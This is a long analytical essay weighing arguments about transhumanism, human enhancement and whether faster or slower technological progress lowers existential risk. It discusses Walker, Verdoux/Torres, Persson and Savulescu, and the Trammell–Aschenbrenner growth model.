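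Surgeons have begun to connect brains to computers, but so far only to restore abilities that people have lost. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman whose illness had made her speech unintelligible could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain. People ordinarily speak at about 160 words a minute, so the implant would not help a healthy person speak faster.

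### Walker's argument by elimination

More treated the improvement of human beings as one good idea among several. Mark Walker made it the main defence against extinction in "Ship of Fools", a 2009 essay in the online magazine *The Global Spiral*. He compared three policies: relinquishing technology, continuing with it but leaving people unaltered, and creating posthumans. He rejected the first two and concluded that posthumans were the best bet. His reason, in a passage that *First Things* quotes, was "a high probability that a human-only future will end in extinction".

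In the passages Verdoux quotes, Walker argued against relinquishment because it would require people to undo existing technology as well as stop developing more. To be completely immune from the harms of genetic engineering, they would have to destroy all its tools and all knowledge of it. He compared this to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which he thought failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment for brewing were everywhere. The same two conditions have allowed amateurs to experiment with DNA, a practice called "biohacking". Walker added that few countries with advanced genetic technology would disarm without good assurances that all the others would too.

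Walker applied a double standard here. He rejected relinquishment because it would not remove the danger completely, but he required posthumans only to be safer than the alternatives. Prohibition looks less hopeless by the second standard. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level and later recovered to 60 or 70 percent. A ban that cut the number of people able to engineer a plague by a third would leave most of the danger in place, but the reduction would still matter in a comparison of risks. Engineering a virus is also much harder than brewing beer, as the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial found.

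Walker rejected continuing without changing human beings because that would leave dual use unaddressed, the same objection he made to Fukuyama. But his own programme would develop the same technologies, so it has the same problem until posthumans exist.

Walker's argument by elimination works only if he considers every option, but his three policies leave out most of the serious proposals. Kurzweil would give up particular designs, Bostrom would change the order of inventions, and governments could license laboratories or police them more closely. People could also adopt several of these proposals at once.

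Relinquishment and transhumanism, which Walker treated as rival policies, can even be stages of one plan, with the first giving people time to pursue the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, want to stop work on the most advanced AI systems now. According to Arc, they also think that people might re-engineer themselves and that their more intelligent descendants might find a way to build a safe superintelligence.

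Walker concluded that fears about misused technology come down to fears about stupidity or viciousness, so the best leaders for a dangerous period would be the brightest and most virtuous beings available. But a leader's wisdom alone doesn't stop a stranger from making a plague. Posthuman leaders would still need inspectors, vaccines and police, all of which ordinary humans could start putting in place today. In a comment published by The New Atlantis, a reader complains that Walker never explains how posthumans would deflect the threat, and asks why the most intelligent, wise and good people don't run the world now.

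The same reader agreed with Walker that people will need new technology to deal with the dangers of existing technology, but called the engineering of human beings a separate question. Later versions of the argument still blur the two. The bookseller ABC describes Elise Bohan's book *Future Superhuman* as arguing that humanity is heading for a superhuman future or, if it blunders, extinction, and that people will need more technology to protect themselves. But unaltered people could run some of that technology, such as a better vaccine factory.

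### Verdoux's pessimistic version

Verdoux defended the same conclusion as Walker but conceded at the start that the transhumanist programme would increase the chance that humanity destroys itself. Verdoux argued only that the alternatives would almost certainly increase it more, and called this position "rational capitulationism".

The pessimism rests partly on the growing number of existential risks. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists 23 categories, and Verdoux counts one or two before 1945. That makes a 12- to 23-fold increase in the century to 2045, when Kurzweil expects the GNR revolution to culminate. Verdoux suggests that this growth could lead to an "existential risk singularity", a time when new dangers appear so quickly that self-destruction is virtually certain.

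A count of categories is poor evidence for this. The count depends on how finely the author divides the dangers, and four of the 23 categories are catch-alls for unforeseen dangers. Bostrom's list also includes natural disease, which existed long before 1945. Verdoux also argues deductively that the risks are growing exponentially, because the worst ones come from GNR and GNR is advancing exponentially. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a technology can advance much faster than the danger it causes. Verdoux admits in the shorter article *Rational Capitulationism*, published under the name Phil Torres, that defences might grow just as fast.

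Verdoux then argues against the alternatives. Bans would leave the work to underground amateurs. A return to hunting and gathering, as anarcho-primitivists propose, would mean mass starvation because the world has far more people than that life could feed, and Verdoux rejects it as morally repugnant.

That suffering is an excellent reason to reject primitivism, but it doesn't show that primitivism makes extinction more likely. Scattered bands of hunter-gatherers could not engineer a virus. Verdoux's premise was that every alternative carries a greater risk of self-annihilation, but this argument is about suffering instead. The shorter article judges the options by plausibility, calling the relinquishment of a whole field "entirely implausible" and transhumanism merely difficult. But showing that people probably won't carry out a plan doesn't show that it would increase the danger if they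 did.

Verdoux also claims that implants, tissue grafts and drugs that improved thinking could help people understand more of what they face, a benefit that doesn't depend on eliminating anything. Human knowledge has grown so much that each person understands a shrinking share of it, which makes the dangers harder to manage.

### How the risks compare

Neither Walker nor Verdoux quantifies the comparison, but invented figures can show what it depends on. Suppose ordinary humans face a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe every year. Creating posthumans takes 40 years and carries its own one-time danger. Once they exist, the yearly chance falls to 0.1 percent.

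| Policy | Total risk over 50 years | Total risk over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| People stay as they are | 22% | 63% |
| Create posthumans, with a one-off danger of 5% | 23% | 34% |
| Create posthumans, with a one-off danger of 20% | 35% | 44% |
| Create posthumans, with a one-off danger of 50% | 59% | 65% |

Over 50 years, posthumans are slightly the worse choice even if the one-off danger is only 5 percent, because people take the risk and then have only ten years to benefit. Over 200 years, they are the better choice unless the danger is above about 47 percent. The safest choice therefore depends on the period considered. Two people could accept every number in the table and still choose differently if one cares mainly about people now alive and the other cares about distant descendants.

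The figures also depend on Walker's most doubtful premise, that the risk would fall by four-fifths once posthumans existed. If the risk stayed at 0.5 percent, creating posthumans would be the worse policy over any period.

### Whether posthumans would be better

The New Atlantis opened with the complaint that Walker's argument is close to a tautology. If the project succeeds as advertised, it will produce smarter and more virtuous beings, who will do smarter and more virtuous things. The argument assumes the success that the project's critics doubt.

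On the risk of failure, Walker thought that posthumans probably wouldn't have much more capacity for evil than people already have or soon will, since people are close to being able to destroy civilisation. The New Atlantis replied that he lacked imagination, because neuroscience may open new ways of causing pain and degradation, and some transhumanists want to remake nature itself. Even if nothing is worse than the end of civilisation, beings who think faster and make fewer mistakes could make that end more likely, which also weakens Walker's argument.

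The magazine also doubted that people would recognise posthuman virtue. Humans call certain traits virtues because of the kind of beings humans are, and posthumans would by definition be another kind. It compared people to a cat that doesn't understand why its owner limits its food. The magazine could have taken the comparison further, since the owner may also have the cat neutered, and the cat has no say in either decision.

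To prevent a catastrophe, however, people only need posthumans not to kill them, which anyone can recognise without understanding everything posthumans value. But nobody could check this in advance. Parents who alter an embryo have to wait decades to see what sort of adult they have produced, and a being much cleverer than its examiners could probably pass whatever test they set.

Another objection is that posthumans would replace human civilisation instead of saving it. First Things joked that the only way to save humanity is to get rid of it ourselves. A review essay in The New Atlantis describes the end point of several transhumanist books as intelligence "embodied in machines rather than man", and says the books are selling human extinction. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argues in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that the most neglected long-term goal is keeping humanity human.

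The strength of this objection depends on how posthumans come about. If living people alter themselves a little at a time, nobody has to die, and their languages, laws and memories can continue. If a company creates a separate population that takes over the economy and the land, humans have lost their world, however virtuous their successors are. Walker wrote of creating a new genus, which could happen either way. Anyone who shares Hoel's view would have to count even a peaceful, complete change into posthumans as a loss, so for them Walker's remedy can't be the best way of saving humanity.

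### Cleverness without kindness

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had attacked half of the transhumanist programme a year before Walker's essay. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008), they argued that making people cleverer without making them more moral would increase the danger. Cleverer people would speed up science and put its weapons within reach of more people, and only a few malicious people would need to use them to cause a catastrophe. In their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they added that harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but hardly any will ever have the chance to save as many.

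Persson and Savulescu thought human morality suits small groups because it evolved in them. People care a great deal about their families and neighbours, less about strangers, and very little about the distant future. They therefore wanted research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They believed such moral enhancement was possible in principle but probably far off. In the meantime, they saw a reason not to support cognitive enhancement, though they did not claim that this reason outweighed the benefits.

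Their objection weakens Verdoux's argument more than Walker's, because Verdoux's positive case relied on cognitive enhancement alone, while Walker hoped for beings who were both smarter and more virtuous.

Moral enhancement would reduce the risk only if would-be attackers took the treatment, and they are the people least likely to volunteer. In the earlier calculation of risk from access, the yearly risk with ten million capable people was 63 percent. A treatment that made half of the would-be attackers harmless would cut it to 39 percent, and one that reached nine-tenths of them would cut it to 9.5 percent. But if 95 percent of the public took the treatment and the remaining 5 percent included everyone who wanted to cause a plague, the risk would not change.

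Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water. A government with that power could do far more than one that only watched its citizens, because it could change what they want, and it might well decide that obedience was a virtue. The officials in charge would also have to start the programme before being treated themselves.

John Harris, a British bioethicist, objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people who cannot choose to do wrong are not free, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid. Persson and Savulescu replied that a kind person is no less free than a cruel one. They also imagined a "God Machine" that would read everyone's thoughts and change a person's intention only when the person was about to do something terrible, such as murder. They thought the machine could be worth having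 even though it would take away some freedom.

Harris's objection is weak when the act is mass murder, because few people value the freedom to commit it and the police already try to take that freedom away. It is much stronger against a drug, which would affect a person's feelings all day and not only when they are tempted.

Harris also thought that clearer thinking was the best moral enhancement available, since prejudice often depends on false beliefs. An experiment by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gives this some support. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate much more. But those players earned more money by cooperating with a partner they would meet again, and someone who wants to destroy civilisation has no such incentive. Intelligence also did not stop Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician,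 from killing people.

Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that Persson and Savulescu had blocked their own remedy, because scientists may need cognitive enhancement to discover how moral enhancement works. But Persson and Savulescu asked for research into moral enhancement to accompany research into cognitive enhancement, which stops neither. Fenton's objection would be serious if they had proposed a ban on cognitive enhancement.

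### Whether enhancement works, and how soon

So far, drugs do little to improve the thinking of healthy adults. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled the available trials and found average gains of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil, which keeps people awake, and 0.21 for methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders. Gains of that size would equal two or three points on an IQ scale, though most of the trials measured skills such as memory and attention. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 volunteers a harder task, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The volunteers put in more effort while on the drugs but chose less well.

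Choosing embryos by their genes could raise intelligence somewhat more, but over a much longer time. Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was promising a gain of more than six points. No child chosen this way is old enough yet to test that claim.

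A gain of six IQ points would matter for Persson and Savulescu's argument, even though it would not create a new kind of being. About one person in 740 now scores above 145. If everyone gained six points, that share would rise to about three and a half times its current level. If malice stayed equally common among these people, there would also be about three and a half times as many exceptionally clever people who wish others harm.

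The evidence on moral enhancement is weaker still. In 2005 researchers reported that oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, made people more willing to trust strangers with money. Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people in 2020 and found no such general effect. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin made people favour their own group, the bias Persson and Savulescu most wanted to overcome.

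It is hard to say what counts as a moral improvement, because the same drug could be an enhancement under one moral theory and the opposite under another. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others, and less likely to reject unfair offers of money. Some philosophers would say that harming one person to save several is right, and accepting unfair offers may reflect a weaker sense of justice.

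Stronger evidence that a drug can reduce harmful conduct comes from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In August 2025 *The BMJ* published a study of nearly 150,000 newly diagnosed people in Sweden. Those who started medication had a rate of first offences about 13 percent lower, and a rate of repeated offences about 25 percent lower, than those who did not. The researchers did not assign the treatment at random, though they used careful methods to compare similar patients. The drugs probably work by reducing impulsiveness, which does not explain why someone would spend two years preparing a pathogen, and they might even help such a person concentrate on the work.

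Genetic enhancement would be slow. A child whose parents chose an embryo in 2026 will be 40 in 2067, and most people reach positions of power later than that. At the 0.5 percent annual risk used in the earlier table, humanity runs an 18 percent risk of catastrophe during the 40 years before the first posthumans exist. Enhancement cannot reduce that risk, so even its supporters need another policy for the meantime. More's hope of merging faces a further difficulty because companies release better AI systems several times a year, while doctors need years to test a single implant.

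### Torres's change of view

The author who wrote as Philippe Verdoux, now known as Émile P. Torres, has since become one of the best-known critics of transhumanism, a movement they once belonged to. According to Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Torres worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil and was an affiliate scholar at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which published the journal containing Verdoux's paper.

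In an interview with R.U. Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (2023), Torres recalled starting out as a critic in the mid-2000s and then becoming "a sort of transhumanist". A main reason was that the technologies seemed inevitable, so it made sense to join the transhumanists and steer the project towards the best result. The 2009 paper relied more on the claim that the alternatives were riskier. But both arguments are more persuasive to people who believe that nobody can stop a technology, because they see every ban as futile.

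Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of related ideologies, beginning with transhumanism and More's extropianism and ending with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Jacobin (2025) reports Torres's view that many leaders in Silicon Valley want superintelligent digital beings to replace biological humans, and that this amounts to a preference for human extinction. In October 2025, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres accused Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about AI. Torres was objecting less to the halt in AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want than to the future they hope will follow it.

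Torres's views changed less than these attacks suggest. Torres had already blamed technology for the danger in 2009 and doubted that history shows progress. A footnote to *Rational Capitulationism* warns readers to be suspicious of words such as "enhancement" until somebody explains the values behind them. In 2023 Torres pressed the point harder, asking what criteria would make one modification better than another. They still thought that editing embryos to prevent horrific diseases could sometimes be permissible, and favoured "good technology", perhaps on a small scale.

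Torres's later criticism is mainly about what transhumanists want and how much influence they have, so a person could accept it and still believe that wiser beings would be safer. But the criticism is relevant to who would choose which traits posthumans have. Walker assumed that people would create posthumans for their virtue, but those who pay for the work may care much more about intelligence, long life or profit.

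## Whether faster or slower progress lowers the total risk

Waiting for a new technology or a treaty carries risks of its own. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. Each year that countries hold nuclear weapons adds another chance of nuclear war. Step risk comes from passing through a transition, however long it takes. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb took a step risk, because a bomb able to ignite the atmosphere would have done so whether they tested it in 1945 or 1955.

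People who want faster progress mostly worry about state risk and hope to get out of danger sooner, while those who want a halt mostly worry about step risk and want time to make the transition safer or avoid it altogether.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), again counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A fair comparison of how faster and slower progress affect survival should count only extinction and collapses from which humanity never recovers, not stagnation.

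### How a halt could strand humanity

If research stopped today, governments would still have nuclear weapons, new diseases would still pass from animals to people, and asteroids would still cross the Earth's orbit. Humanity would have to go without any future technology that might have ended these threats. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

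The argument is weak for asteroids, because people already have much of the technology they need to prevent an impact. Bostrom estimated in 2002 that an asteroid or comet at least 1 kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years. It would probably have to measure 3 to 10 kilometres to kill everyone. Astronomers had then catalogued only a small fraction of the dangerous ones, but they have since found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

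It is hard to name an invention that would reduce the risk of nuclear war and that a halt would prevent. Governments cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 by choosing to dismantle them, and diplomats could continue that work during a halt. The argument fits natural pandemics best, since better vaccines come from the same biological research that a broad halt would stop.

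### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and that a new technology would end it but carries a step risk of 10 percent if people introduce it after 50 years. The chance of surviving the state risk for 50 years is 0.999^50, so the cumulative risk is about 4.9 percent. Over 100 years it is about 9.5 percent. Waiting 100 years instead of 50 therefore lowers the total risk only if the extra preparation cuts the step risk by more than about 4.6 percentage points, to below 5.4 percent. If the step risk at 50 years were already under 4.9 percent, even removing it completely would not offset the state risk from waiting another 50 years.

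Other plausible numbers reverse the verdict.

| State risk per year | Step risk after 50 years | Step risk after 100 years | Total risk, 50 years | Total risk, 100 years | Safer course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | Faster |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2% | 14.4% | 11.3% | Slower |
| 0.01% | 10% | 7% | 10.4% | 7.9% | Slower |
| 1% | 10% | 2% | 45.5% | 64.1% | Faster |

A pause can also be worthwhile only up to a point, because the easiest precautions usually come first. Suppose the step risk starts at 10 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, total risk is lowest after a 22-year wait. By then the step risk is about 1 percent, and waiting another year would add more risk than it removes. If the state risk is 1 percent a year, the best wait is only one year.

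There is reason to worry about who decides when to go ahead, because a government that fears its own destruction may put its state risk at 1 percent a year when the risk to humanity is 0.1 percent. It would then go ahead after one year, with a step risk of 9 percent, although humanity would be safer if it waited another 21 years.

All these figures assume that the step ends the state risk. If that risk continued unchanged afterwards, hurrying would not improve safety, and the slower course, with its smaller step risk, would always be better.

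### Natural and human-made risk

Whether faster progress lowers the total risk depends heavily on the size of the state risk, and there is some evidence about how much of that risk comes from natural threats. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries and typical mammal species last about 10,000 centuries. Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall had calculated in 2019 that the risk is probably lower still, below 1 in 870,000 a year. If it had been as high as that, the human genus would have had only about a one in ten chance of lasting the two million years that it has.

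Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety from natural disease than from asteroids. Travel, the food trade and city life may make a global pandemic more likely than before, as Bostrom noted, and Stone Age people didn't face those conditions. The evidence is weaker still for human-made dangers, which Bostrom calls threats that "we have no track record of surviving".

Estimates of human-made risk are judgements, and they vary widely. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 1 percent. Even 1 percent by 2100 is about 0.013 percent a year, more than a hundred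 times the upper limit on natural risk.

Natural threats alone therefore give people almost no reason to hurry. A risk of 1 in 870,000 a year adds up to about 0.01 percentage points over another century of waiting. The stranding argument has to rely on the human-made dangers that would remain after a halt. The totals above cover more than those dangers, because they include inventions nobody has made yet.

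In 2020, Ord estimated the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If a halt left the world with only the first two, the state risk would be about 0.002 percent a year, and waiting a century would add 0.2 percentage points of risk. If laboratories can already make a plague that could end civilisation, engineered pandemics belong in the state risk too, and the same wait would add about 3.5 points. There is therefore good reason to think a halt fairly safe only if the worst biological weapons are still out of reach.

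### The growth model

Economists have worked out the case for speed in more detail. Aschenbrenner drafted a model in 2020, while at Columbia University. He suggested that people may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, rewrote the model with him.

In the simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the yearly chance of catastrophe, called the hazard rate, depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of never having a catastrophe depends on the hazard rate added up over the whole future. If the rate never falls towards zero, that sum grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. Permanent stagnation would hold the rate constant, so it would end in catastrophe at any rate above zero. At 0.1 percent a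 year, for example, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand.

If the yearly danger eventually falls, faster progress lowers the total risk because people spend fewer years at each dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

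They argue that the hazard eventually falls because people get richer. A society can give up some consumption for safety, by forbidding a risky way of making something or by paying for early detection of new diseases. When people are poor, they need the consumption more. As they get richer, an extra dollar adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to buy much more safety. The hazard first rises with technology, then falls as safety spending overtakes it. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution in growing economies.

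In the model's mathematics, the hazard rate δ is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually consume, and δ̄ is a constant. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Survival is possible only under two conditions:

- β must be greater than α. A growing society can then reduce the hazard without becoming poorer, by keeping its consumption level and spending all its new wealth on safety.
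- A number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, must be greater than 1. When γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. When it is 1.5, the dollar is worth about 35 percent as much.

If γ is 1 or less, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies to support a value above 1.

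They ran a simulation with γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2 percent a year. They set the present hazard at 0.1 percent a year, to match the figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, and chose the other values so that the hazard would start to fall in about 25 years. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving from now on was about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

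That is a small gain for a free leap of ten years. The leap avoids about 1.1 percent of risk, so it would do more harm than good if it carried a step risk of much more than 1 percent. At these values the hazard also falls slowly, by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

### What the result depends on

For faster progress to lower the total risk, safety measures have to speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology alone speeds up. With slow technological growth, the hazard falls fast enough to leave some chance of survival, but with faster growth, the safety measures never catch up and the chance is zero. Supporters of differential technological development want to avoid this situation, and nothing in the model makes it unlikely.

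The result also depends on good policy. The model has one planner who weighs consumption against safety for everybody, though the planner need not care much about the distant future. In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's early work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however much they consume. The objection is serious, since American income per head has more than tripled since 1960 and the government is still buying new nuclear missiles. Likewise, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that the danger from a race to build human-level AI depends partly on market structure and institutions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their result.

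The philosopher David Thorstad attacked a different assumption of the 2020 model, that existential risk comes from consumption. According to a *Summary* of his criticism, the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology instead, and without the link to consumption the model gave no strong reason to expect the risk to fall. In the 2024 version, technology itself raises the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection, and it does answer it as Thorstad put it. But their planner still reduces risk by giving up consumption, and it is unclear what a rich society could buy to protect itself from a rival's missiles or a virus released by a stranger.

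Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, further weakens the case for speed. Suppose the future holds 100 dangerous experiments, each with a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation. The total risk is 9.5 percent whether scientists do them in ten years or a hundred, and the only way to lower it is to skip some of them. If crowding the experiments together makes each one more dangerous, perhaps because inspectors can't keep up, then speed raises the total. Speed can lower it if one precaution covers many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses does this, but safety equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula gives too much weight to shared precautions like sewage testing.

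### The revision of 2025 and a rival model

In December 2025 the two economists published a revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which gives step risk a larger role. They look for the growth rate that minimizes the total risk and conclude that it is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate. Growth beyond it makes them less safe, whereas the earlier model mostly supported going faster.

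The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), drew a much stronger conclusion, that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". A passage it quotes from the revised paper does not support this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write there that if doubling the number of experiments more than doubles the yearly danger, faster growth increases the step risk, and the safest growth rate can be finite. They add that the safest rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, but it doesn't show that the world is now moving too slowly.

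By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes one scenario in which faster growth makes extinction more likely, because AI runs the world, does nothing to reduce existential risk, and the chance of extinction rises with consumption. If extra consumption loses its value quickly (γ above 1), the model's planner would almost never accept such AI. The same condition makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. In both models, rich people care more about staying alive than about getting richer, but in Growiec and Prettner's scenario they can't buy safety as they can in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, so they can only refuse the technology.

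Even the original models can support caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on Aschenbrenner's draft and on earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. Both models suggest that societies give safety more priority over growth as they get richer. The paper concludes that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, all else being equal.

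### How humanity's story ends

Economists often argue for advancing progress by reasoning that if all progress came a year earlier, people would be better off in every later year. Ord noticed that this argument depends on the future never ending. He compares it to a Ponzi scheme, because people in each year receive the next year's improvements and no one is ever left with the loss.

Suppose humanity has five years left, and the quality of life in those years is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 15. Advancing progress by a year removes the first year. If the end comes on a fixed date, as it would with an asteroid, people gain a better year at the end and live through 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 20. If progress causes the end, through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year sooner, and people live through only 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14. Ord compares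 this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

Ord doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad. If life in humanity's final years were ten times as good as life now, a chance of just over 10 percent that the end date is fixed would make advancing progress good on average. But this argument is about quality of life, so it doesn't help someone who cares only about survival. Ord also considers whether progress could lengthen the future by protecting people from natural threats, but finds little natural risk to remove.

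Ord's case of an end that comes sooner when progress is faster is a form of step risk, in which speed changes the date of a disaster but not its probability. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, faster progress avoids part of the danger, so more people's descendants survive. Ord mentions this possibility too, and thinks nobody yet knows enough to say which case is closer to the truth. He suggests advancing some kinds of progress, such as better morals and institutions, ahead of others, and perhaps even delaying science and technology. He adds that his argument leaves open whether progress is better than no progress.

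### The case for going slower

The strongest argument for slowing down is the historical record. As Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, humans have survived for about 300,000 years at a natural risk so small that it is hard to detect. In about 80 years, technology has added a risk that even the less alarmed forecasters put at a hundred times the natural one. Nobody has yet seen that added risk fall permanently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves write that, given such a history, the hope of a reversal "may seem naive".

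If the reversal never comes, faster progress only brings the disaster closer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, a slow world and a fast one then count as equal, because the chance of eventual catastrophe is 100 percent in both. But the people living in them would face very different risks. A world that stops at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year lasts a thousand years on average, while one that continues to 1 percent and stays there lasts a hundred. Over the next two centuries, the risk of catastrophe is 18 percent in the first and 87 percent in the second. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1.

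Verdoux counted a rise in risk categories from one or two to the 23 in Bostrom's list. Verdoux admitted that this count does not measure danger directly, but thought it reasonable to assume that more categories mean more danger. The assumption is weak, because one category with a 5 percent chance of disaster adds more risk than 22 categories with a 0.1 percent chance each, which together add about 2.2 percent.

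The list was also never meant for comparing periods. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes, exploding stars and several other natural threats because he thought them too unlikely to kill everyone, and all of these existed before 1945. He included the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that could be shut down, which would have been just as real a danger in 1800. Categories stay on the list even when the risk shrinks, as it did when astronomers found most of the large asteroids, and new ones are added as soon as somebody thinks of them. Bostrom counts the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere as a real risk at the time, although physicists now know it was impossible. The number of risks on the list therefore partly reflects how many dangers people have thought of. The gap between natural and human-made risk is much better evidence for Verdoux's conclusion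 than the count.

Verdoux's broader point, that new technology keeps adding dangers, does not depend on the count. If a technology ended today's state risk of 0.1 percent a year but created a new one of 0.2 percent, people would have taken the step risk and ended up less safe, even though the technology worked as promised. The stranding argument works only if the step leads to a safe condition, and nobody has shown that it would.

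The strongest objection to stagnation applies only if the halt is permanent. At a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, a 20-year pause adds about 2 percentage points of risk, and people can resume afterwards with whatever they have learned. Halting one technology may add even less, since giving up free-living replicators, for example, would not delay any vaccines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed is about technology as a whole, and they support measures against particular risks when these are "sufficiently targeted" and do little to slow general progress. On this point, their position is compatible with Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment and with a moderate reading of Joy's proposal.

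## What delay costs, and who bears it

A 20-year pause could delay treatments that would have saved some of the about 62 million people who die every year, though it may add only a little to the risk of extinction. Max More thought relinquishment was wrong in large part because of such deaths.

### More's two ethical claims

In his Extropy Institute essay, More wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and saw it happening every day, one person at a time, in what he called the "serial extinction of humanity". He thought people excuse ageing as natural because it has always killed them. He complained that crowds protested against genetically modified crops but never marched for faster research into ageing. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and implants to defeat many diseases, and thought holding these technologies back would make people complicit in the deaths that followed.

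Whether he was right depends partly on facts. A halt leads to deaths only if the halted technology would have worked, and only for as long as the halt delays it. Nobody gave up GNR after 2000, and doctors still have no treatment that stops ageing, so Joy's plan would have made no difference to most of the well over a billion deaths since then. The harm also depends on how much the halt covers. On the moderate reading of Joy's proposal, nobody would lose an implant, although More wrote as if Joy would deny implants to people who were regaining their sight or hearing.

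The phrase "serial extinction" also obscures the fact that when people die one at a time, their children, languages and unfinished work usually outlive them, whereas extinction ends those too. But the loss may be just as great for the person who dies, and More had good reason to say that people pay too little attention to ordinary deaths.

Golden rice, which Joy thought was probably a good thing, shows how delay can harm people who had no part in choosing it. Its inventors announced it in January 2000. The Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The World Health Organization has estimated that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Caution caused only part of the delay, since the first version contained too little beta-carotene,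 which the body turns into vitamin A. Nobody knows how many children the rice would have reached. But those who might have benefited were poor, and many of the crop's opponents lived in countries where hardly anyone lacks vitamin A.

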